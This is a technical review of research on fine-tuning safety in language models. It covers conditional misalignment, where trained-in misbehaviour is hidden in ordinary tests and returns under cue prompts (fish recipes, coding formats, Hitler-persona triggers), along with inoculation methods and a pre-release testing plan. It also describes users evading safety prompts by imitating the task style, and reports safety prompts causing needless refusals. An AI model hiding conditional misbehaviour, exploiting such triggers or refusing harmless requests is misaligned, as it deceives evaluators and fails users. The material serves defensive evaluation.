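A trait tied to its training prompt can return when that prompt is used again. Tan and colleagues noticed that a short system prompt about writing code brought back emergent misalignment in their inoculated models, though their paper words the prompt once as writing "secure code" and once as writing "insecure code". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in detail in *Conditional misalignment*. They define the term as bad behaviour that is absent in ordinary tests but appears when the prompt resembles the training data.

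In the simplest experiment, the training data were recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. After training on a set with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about making money quickly mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when the question about boredom on a road trip was changed to ask about a fishing trip. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was the same as before fine-tuning.

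They also mixed insecure code with ordinary chat examples in which the assistant behaves well, or trained on the code first and the chat examples afterwards. The coding cue in the table is a system prompt that instructs the model to format its answer as a Python string and doesn't mention security or harm.

| Model | Training data | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
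| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Coding | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | Coding | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | Coding | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | Coding | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples | Coding | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code that users request for teaching | Class materials | Near zero | 7.1% |

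Even a set with 90% bad examples produced a model that looked safe without the cue. The 10,000 further examples of good behaviour worked much better than mixing. They left unwanted behaviour in only 0.41% of responses with the cue, about ten times the rate without it and concentrated in two of the eight questions. A test without the cue would have missed this small remainder. The teaching result also varied by model, since GPT-4o showed the behaviour only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

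Dubiński and colleagues cite a larger example from Anthropic, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned to reward hack and trained it to behave safely in chat. The misalignment disappeared in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks.

### Inoculated models and unexpected triggers

The inoculation prompt is the most reliable trigger of unwanted behaviour in inoculated models, but Dubiński and colleagues found many others. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the evil-assistant prompt. The copies gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the untuned model and a model trained on secure code did not.

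They got stronger effects with 90 training examples whose answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The 90 examples shared an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the trained models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers when this instruction was present. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this in nine of ten models. When the researchers put that prompt back, those nine gave the name almost every time. Some also gave it often when told to be funny in roleplay, and some gave it under the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, the name returned only under close paraphrases of that prompt, so the outcome depends heavily on wording.

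How the training answers are produced also affects misalignment under the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues had models give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers, 11.6% of its replies to the standard questions were misaligned under that prompt, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's answers. It gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite prompts. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning.

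These results may help explain why inoculation has worked well in practice. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model reasons in writing and trains on its own answers, but their main evaluations didn't include the inoculation prompt. Anthropic has started using the method when training its Claude models.

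### Breaking the link with mixed data

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. If the fine-tuning data give bad security advice, every mention of a security problem comes with a bad answer, because the good examples mixed in as protection never mention one. The model can therefore tell how to behave from the subject alone, without attending to what the user wants.

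Their remedy takes the opening sentences of the fine-tuning prompts, where users describe their situation, and adds them to the start of ordinary requests that have good answers. For example, a sentence about running a small firm's network might come before a request for a soup recipe, with the original recipe kept as the answer. A simple text rule extracts the sentences, so nobody has to label examples or identify the subject. These modified examples replace half of the protective examples, which keeps the amount of training the same.

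Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on bad security, legal and medical advice, and added protective examples equal to 20% of the data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers when one sentence about the user's situation came before a general question. The diluted sets mixed 600 bad examples with 5,400 good conversations.

| Data and protection | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
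| All bad advice, no protection | 63.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| All bad advice, ordinary good examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| All bad advice, ContextLift | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| Diluted, no protection | 11.5 | 16.9 | 22.0 |
| Diluted, ordinary good examples | 7.5 | 13.9 | 18.3 |
| Diluted, ContextLift | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

With ordinary good examples, only 1.9% to 5.6% of answers were misaligned without the cue, even when all the fine-tuning data were bad. A provider who tested without cues would have thought the protection had worked.

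Most of the benefit came from putting any description of a situation before the request. Copies without an added sentence did no better than ordinary good examples. Copies with sentences from everyday conversations cut the rates to 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%, and sentences from the fine-tuning data cut them further. On four harmless tasks, accuracy with ContextLift stayed within 1.3 points of plain fine-tuning.

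The method doesn't correct the bad advice itself. On direct requests for security, legal or medical advice, 92.9% to 98.6% of the answers were still bad after training on the undiluted sets. It also covers only cues that appear in the users' prompts, so it would miss a cue in the system prompt or output format. The evidence comes from one model, one judge and cues on the same subjects as the lifted sentences.

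### Better versions of inoculation

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, changed which examples carry the inoculation prompt. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, suits data in which most examples show a wanted and an unwanted trait together and a few show only the wanted one. The owner repeats some of these clean examples with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including some that forbid it. All the other examples carry the inoculation prompt. The model thus sees good behaviour under many prompts, including ones worded like the inoculation prompt.

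They tested six pairs of traits on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, and repetition raised their share of training to 25%. In every pair, the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts that didn't ask for it than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. In the three pairs that involved harmful advice, emergent misalignment was also lower. Repetition alone didn't account for this, because a model trained on the same clean examples equally often, but with the inoculation prompt on all of them, did worse.

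The unwanted trait leaked much more when some of the supposedly clean examples contained it, but leaving a clean example in the inoculated group did little harm. An owner should therefore treat as clean only the examples they are sure of. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that repeating these examples helped even when they made up 1% of the data. With their method, the trait still leaked more across prompts than it did after training on a full set of clean examples, which remains the better choice for anyone who has one.

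The model also still showed the trait when asked to. Replacing up to half of the inoculated bad answers with good ones reduced the trait roughly in proportion, but much of it remained under the inoculation prompt.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the prompt with a small adapter, trained on separate data that show only the unwanted trait. They freeze this adapter and attach it while a second adapter learns the real task from data that show both the wanted and unwanted traits. The frozen adapter supplies the unwanted trait during training, much as an inoculation prompt does. For deployment, they discard it and keep the second adapter.

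The adapters remove the need for a prompt that can draw out the trait. In one test, the training answers were in French and encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't produce on request. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, but with the adapters it learned French without reliably learning the cipher. The adapters also worked for hate speech, which a safety-trained model refuses to write even when the prompt asks for it.

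Adapters produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than prompts did. Riché and colleagues tried three versions in nine settings, and the version that best preserved the wanted trait also had the most triggers. Adapters gave the best trade-offs on average, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell how much better they were.

### The consequence for PTST

The PTST results show a milder version of the same pattern. The damage to Llama 2-Chat's refusals appeared mainly under the training template, so an owner who tested only with the serving template would have missed most of it.

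The two problems differ in what the model has learned. Most of the models in the conditional misalignment experiments trained on harmful or deceptive answers, and the cue brought out broad misbehaviour such as extreme views and dangerous advice. The maths data contained no such answers. Using the bare template again made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test for emergent misalignment. The high rates after training on insecure code therefore can't be used to estimate the risk after PTST on harmless data.

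Harmless data can cause the problem too. Training on the answers about odd musical and artistic tastes produced emergent misalignment, and context confusion can arise from good advice. Support logs with a few bad answers are even closer to the diluted datasets that Dubiński and colleagues studied. None of these studies tested whether PTST's safety prompt suppresses or triggers the unwanted behaviour that such data cause.

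Users may also be able to supply the cue themselves. PTST prevents them from using the training template, but they can still imitate the style and subject of the training data. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, harmful requests in that style often got past the safety prompt.

Mai and Kaczér give a reason why refusals in the training template should help. Without them, the template appears only before answers, and the model can learn to associate it with answering. The refusals that Lyu and colleagues added worked well for plain harmful requests but less well for GSM-Danger, perhaps because none of them followed a maths problem. Starting some of the harmful requests with lines from the task data would be an easy way to cover such cases, much as Paraphrase does by rewriting the requests, but it hasn't been tried with PTST.

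Combining PTST with inoculation needs more care because a safety prompt that forbids a trait can closely resemble an inoculation prompt that asks for it. Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction against the unwanted habit slightly improved most of their inoculated review-rating models. But Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt forbidding unexpected characters could bring back the character it was meant to exclude. An owner who uses both methods should word the two prompts as differently as possible and include the safety prompt when testing for the inoculated trait.

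## Testing a fine-tuned model before release

After choosing a template pair, the model's owner still has to check that it worked, because results for one model, task and safety prompt often don't carry over to another. The check compares the model before and after fine-tuning, under every prompt it could plausibly receive in deployment.

### The test plan

1. Before training, write out the four prompts in the table below, collect the test requests, and decide which results would stop the release.
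2. Score the untuned model under all four prompts.
3. Fine-tune, then score the new model with the same requests, judge and sampling settings.
4. Read a sample of the answers by hand, including some that the judge marked as safe.
5. Repeat the training with at least two more random seeds. If that costs too much, have the one model answer the requests several times.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the prompt, the sampling settings or the weights change.

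| Prompt | What it contains | What a rise in harmful answers means |
|---|---|---|
| Serving template | The full text around users' messages, with the safety prompt | Ordinary users can get harmful answers |
| Serving template without its safety prompt | The same text with the safety prompt deleted | The owner depends on the safety prompt staying in place |
| Training template | The text around the training examples | Fine-tuning damaged the refusals, even if the serving template hides it |
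| Imitation of the task data | The serving template, with requests phrased like the training examples | Users who copy the style of the task can get past the safety prompt |

If the owner made the training template by deleting the safety prompt from the serving template, two of the four prompts are identical, which leaves three to test. All four differ if, for example, the owner trained with chat:alpaca and serves with chat:llama.

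Under each prompt, the owner measures the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and task accuracy. For the imitation prompt, the owner needs harmful requests in the style of the task, like those in GSM-Danger, and harmless ones that look similar, such as a maths problem about a shop that sells knives. This prompt doesn't need a separate accuracy test because the task's test questions already have that style. A few general questions in the same style may also reveal conditional misalignment, in which bad behaviour returns when a prompt resembles the training data.

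Testing the untuned model first can prevent a wasted training run. If it already gives many harmful answers under the serving template, the owner needs a better starting model or a better safety prompt.

### Choosing the requests and the judge

A test that uses an easy list of harmful requests can miss nearly all the safety damage from fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.26% on AdvBench and 11.00% on DirectHarm4 for the same model. The model's owner should test with at least one list as hard as DirectHarm4 and add harmful requests from the model's own subject.

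The judge's cut-off matters too, since counting only the top harm score leaves out partly harmful answers. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested models on 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful questions. They labelled each answer by hand as a full refusal, a partial refusal (a mix of refusing and complying) or full compliance. An early version of Mistral 7B Instruct, running with Mistral AI's safety prompt, fully complied with 3.5% of the harmful questions and partly refused another 9%. Its failure rate is therefore 3.5% or 12.5%, depending on whether the mixed answers count. An owner who uses a five-point scale can report both the share of answers that scored 5 and the share that scored 3 or more.

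A model can comply with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One wrote a mild remark about the economy and the other wrote a list of obscenities, and the study's judge marked both as fulfilling the request. Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, scored the mild remark 0.04 and the obscenities 0.90.

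Automatic judges also make obvious mistakes. Röttger and colleagues tried counting any answer that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, which misclassified a helpful GPT-4 reply about disposing of a dead hamster because it began with condolences. For the Mistral model with its safety prompt, people found full refusals on 87.5% of the harmful questions, compared with 67% for phrase matching and 67.5% for a GPT-4 judge. The automatic methods still ranked the models in the same order as people did. Automatic scores are therefore more reliable for comparing two models than for deciding whether one model meets a fixed limit.

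Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found similar problems more recently in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to sort answers into six types. One person then labelled 105 of the answers and chose the same type as the model for 72. Most disagreements involved answers that offered safe help instead of a flat refusal. Fine-tuned models may give many such borderline answers, so the model's owner should read some before trusting an automatic judge's figures.

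### How much results vary between runs

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral v0.3 on Dolly and a sample of Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples. They used LoRA at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ for five epochs, saved the model after every epoch, and repeated each run with five random seeds. With some further runs, this gave 150 saved models.

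The models were tested on SORRY-Bench, which contains 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. A separate model, trained by SORRY-Bench's creators, judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled. It is similar to an attack success rate (ASR), but it counts more answers than an ASR that includes only those with the top harmfulness rating.

Fine-tuning raised the score in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four epochs with identical settings scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Scores also varied between repeated tests of a single model, and more so for the fine-tuned models than for the untuned ones. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for a racist request in one test and wrote racist abuse in another.

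Part of this variation comes from the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely next token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely one. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. A test at temperature zero can therefore underestimate the harmfulness of a service that runs at 0.7. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing with every setting that users can change.

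The experiment by Fraser and colleagues is a good reason to repeat runs, but its nine-point spread doesn't show how much a PTST result would vary. They didn't vary the system prompt, which they list as future work. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the download addresses they give contain the names of the versions without chat training, which would have had weak refusals from the start. Scores near 0.8 can also vary more than an ASR near 1%.

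### What 4 harmful answers in 400 can show

Even a perfectly repeatable model gives an uncertain ASR, because the test uses a limited number of requests. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If a tester repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the model's true rate. The Wilson interval is a version that works well for small percentages. For an observed rate p on n requests, its ends are

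( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 4 harmful answers in 400 requests, p is 0.01 and n is 400. The formula gives 0.0147 ± 0.0108, or about 0.4% to 2.5%.

| Harmful answers | Requests | ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 4 | 400 | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.5% |
| 10 | 400 | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.5% |
| 72 | 400 | 18.0% | 14.5% to 22.1% |
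| 4 | 100 | 4.0% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 12 | 100 | 12.0% | 7.0% to 19.8% |

The intervals for 4 and 10 harmful answers overlap, so an owner can't use them to choose between two template pairs with ASRs of 1.0% and 2.5%. The gap between 1.0% and 18.0%, roughly the difference between PTST and matched templates on Llama 2-Chat, is far too large to be due to the choice of requests. Even if a test finds no harmful answers, the true rate could be nearly 1%, which could mean many harmful answers in a busy service.

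A paired comparison can detect smaller differences, because both models answer the same requests. Suppose the model with 10 harmful answers failed on the same 4 requests as the other model and on 6 more. All 6 differences are then in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). This suggests that the two models differ, but it doesn't show that one template pair is better, since another training seed might reverse the order.

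The Wilson interval accounts only for variation from the choice of requests, and training adds its own variation. Two Llama runs with the same recipe scored 0.73 and 0.82 on 440 requests, and their intervals, 69% to 77% and 78% to 85%, don't overlap. These were the lowest and highest of five runs, so a gap between them is less surprising than it would be for two runs picked at random, but an owner with one run can't know where in the range its score falls.

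### The cost of a safety prompt in needless refusals

PTST adds a safety prompt to every request, which can make the model refuse harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and the Mistral model with and without their makers' safety prompts. With Meta's prompt, the Llama model refused to say where to buy a can of coke. Röttger and colleagues say that Meta stopped using the prompt by default partly in response to an early version of their paper.

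The refusals in the next table are full refusals only. The last two columns apply a method from signal detection theory, which separates how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones (d′) from how ready it is to refuse anything (c). If H is the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of harmless requests refused, and z(·) converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

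d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

A higher d′ means better separation, and a lower c means more refusals of every kind.

| Model | Safety prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | No | 97.5% | 14.0% | 3.04 | −0.44 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 99.5% | 38.0% | 2.88 | −1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 23.5% | 0.8% | 1.69 | 1.57 |
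| Mistral 7B | Yes | 87.5% | 9.6% | 2.46 | 0.08 |

The prompt was a poor tradeoff for Llama 2-Chat. It added 4 refusals among the 200 harmful questions but 60 among the 250 harmless ones, and d′ fell slightly. For Mistral, which had weak refusals, it added 128 refusals of harmful questions and 22 of harmless ones, and d′ rose.

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran this analysis on a much larger scale, with 13 chat models and eight kinds of system prompt at three levels of detail. Prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering. It was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models. More detailed prompts, ending with a default action for uncertain cases, lowered average c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 and 2.41). An owner who makes a safety prompt stricter should therefore expect more needless refusals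 as well as fewer harmful answers. The three newest commercial models answered only 28 to 30 test questions each, so the evidence on them is limited.

Safety prompts also increase needless refusals in newer models. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts? (2026)* tested a system prompt that asks the model to consider the harm of information combined from a long text. The share of safe responses to attacks that rely on such combinations rose from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. But on 100 sensitive but harmless queries, needless refusals rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also reports more needless refusals under prompts that stress safety, on three test sets.

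None of these studies fine-tuned a model and then added the prompt. Lyu and colleagues measured harmful answers and task accuracy but not needless refusals, so PTST's effect on needless refusals is unknown. Fine-tuning may make the model less ready to refuse, in which case the safety prompt would cause fewer of them than it did with the original Llama 2-Chat. Eiras and colleagues saw fewer needless refusals after fine-tuning, which supports this possibility.

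Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) used 15 public tests to audit models that other people had fine-tuned and published. Eight models based on Llama 3.2 1B refused fewer harmless requests than the original chat model, by 2.6 percentage points on average. Four based on Qwen3 1.7B all refused more harmless requests, by 20.1 points on average. One of the Qwen models became 18.5 points safer on harmful requests, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 29.7 points. An owner who tracked only harmful answers would have counted that model as a success.

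### When the owner loses control of the prompt

A well-meaning owner can still lose the serving template by publishing the weights, letting customers write system prompts, or connecting the model to another product whose software omits the safety prompt. Default prompts like MosaicML's are particularly easy to lose, because any system prompt a customer writes replaces the default.

The results for other test templates are then the relevant ones. The table, rearranged from Lyu and colleagues, shows the ASR on DirectHarm4, in per cent, for Llama 2-Chat after maths training. Chat:alpaca stands in for a customer's own system prompt, though it also adds headings around the message.

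| What surrounds the user's message | Untuned | Trained with chat:vanilla | Trained with chat:vanilla and safety examples | Trained with chat:llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's safety prompt (chat:llama) | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 18.08 |
| Chat markers only (chat:vanilla) | 2.75 | 11.00 | 0.25 | 6.83 |
| A system prompt without safety text (chat:alpaca) | 4.75 | 20.50 | 3.50 | 18.92 |
| No chat markers (text:alpaca) | 16.25 | 33.50 | Not reported | 63.00 |

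When a customer's prompt replaces the safety prompt on a model tuned with PTST, the ASR is about 20%, which is worse than with no system prompt. A model trained with the safety prompt does about as badly under the same customer prompt.

Adding safety examples to the training data helps much more. With them, the model trained with chat:vanilla gave harmful answers to fewer than 4% of ordinary harmful requests under all three chat templates. The examples help much less against harmful requests that imitate the fine-tuning task. When tested with chat:alpaca, the same model gave harmful answers to 28% of the GSM-Danger requests, compared with 52% without safety examples. An owner who expects the prompt to be removed therefore needs to train the model to refuse both kinds of request, and to test both.

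A separate filter such as Llama Guard also protects against a missing prompt, because it can check both the user's request and the model's answer, whatever template the model used. It works for customers' prompts and faulty integrations as long as the traffic passes through the owner's servers. It can't protect published weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter. An owner should use a filter when the ASR without the safety prompt is too high to accept and safety examples don't lower it, or when the training data may contain harmful answers.

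The owner should test the model both with and without the filter, since a good filter can hide serious damage to the model. Fraser and colleagues ran into this problem when they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. The model's harmfulness score went down, and they suspected extra moderation that they couldn't see. The fine-tuned model answered few harmful requests, but its answers were sometimes more toxic than the original model's.

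Some teams receive a model that someone else fine-tuned, with no record of the training template. They can't test the training template, but they can test the common chat and text formats. Han and Takahashi propose a repair for this case that needs no further training. From the original chat model, they estimate a direction v in its internal states by subtracting the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then change selected weight matrices W in the fine-tuned model by

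ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

which strengthens whatever part of each matrix's output already lies along v, by an amount λ. For the eight Llama models, fine-tuning had cost 4.9 points of safety on average and the patch added 8.5, with little change in needless refusals or general ability. The trade-offs were sharper on Qwen. Han and Takahashi didn't test the patch against jailbreaks optimised for the patched model or against people with access to the weights, who could simply take it out.

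### Choosing by situation

| Situation | Templates | Result that should decide the release | Further protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner controls the prompt and the data are harmless | PTST | Serving template, with plain and task-style requests | Task-style refusals if such requests get through |
| The data may contain harmful answers | PTST | The same, measured over several seeds | Safety examples, a training method that limits the damage, and a filter |
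| Customers write their own system prompts | PTST, with software that adds the safety prompt to theirs | Serving template with several realistic customer prompts | Safety examples, and a filter if the software can't add the prompt |
| An integration may drop the safety prompt | PTST | Serving template without its safety prompt | Safety examples and a filter on the owner's servers |
| The owner publishes the weights | Training without a safety prompt, and a recommended serving template | Highest ASR under any common template | Safety examples in plain and task styles |
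| Someone else fine-tuned the model | A safety prompt in service | Highest ASR under any template that users could reach | A filter, or a patch to the weights |
| The untuned model fails under the serving template | None yet | The untuned model's own scores | A different starting model or safety prompt |
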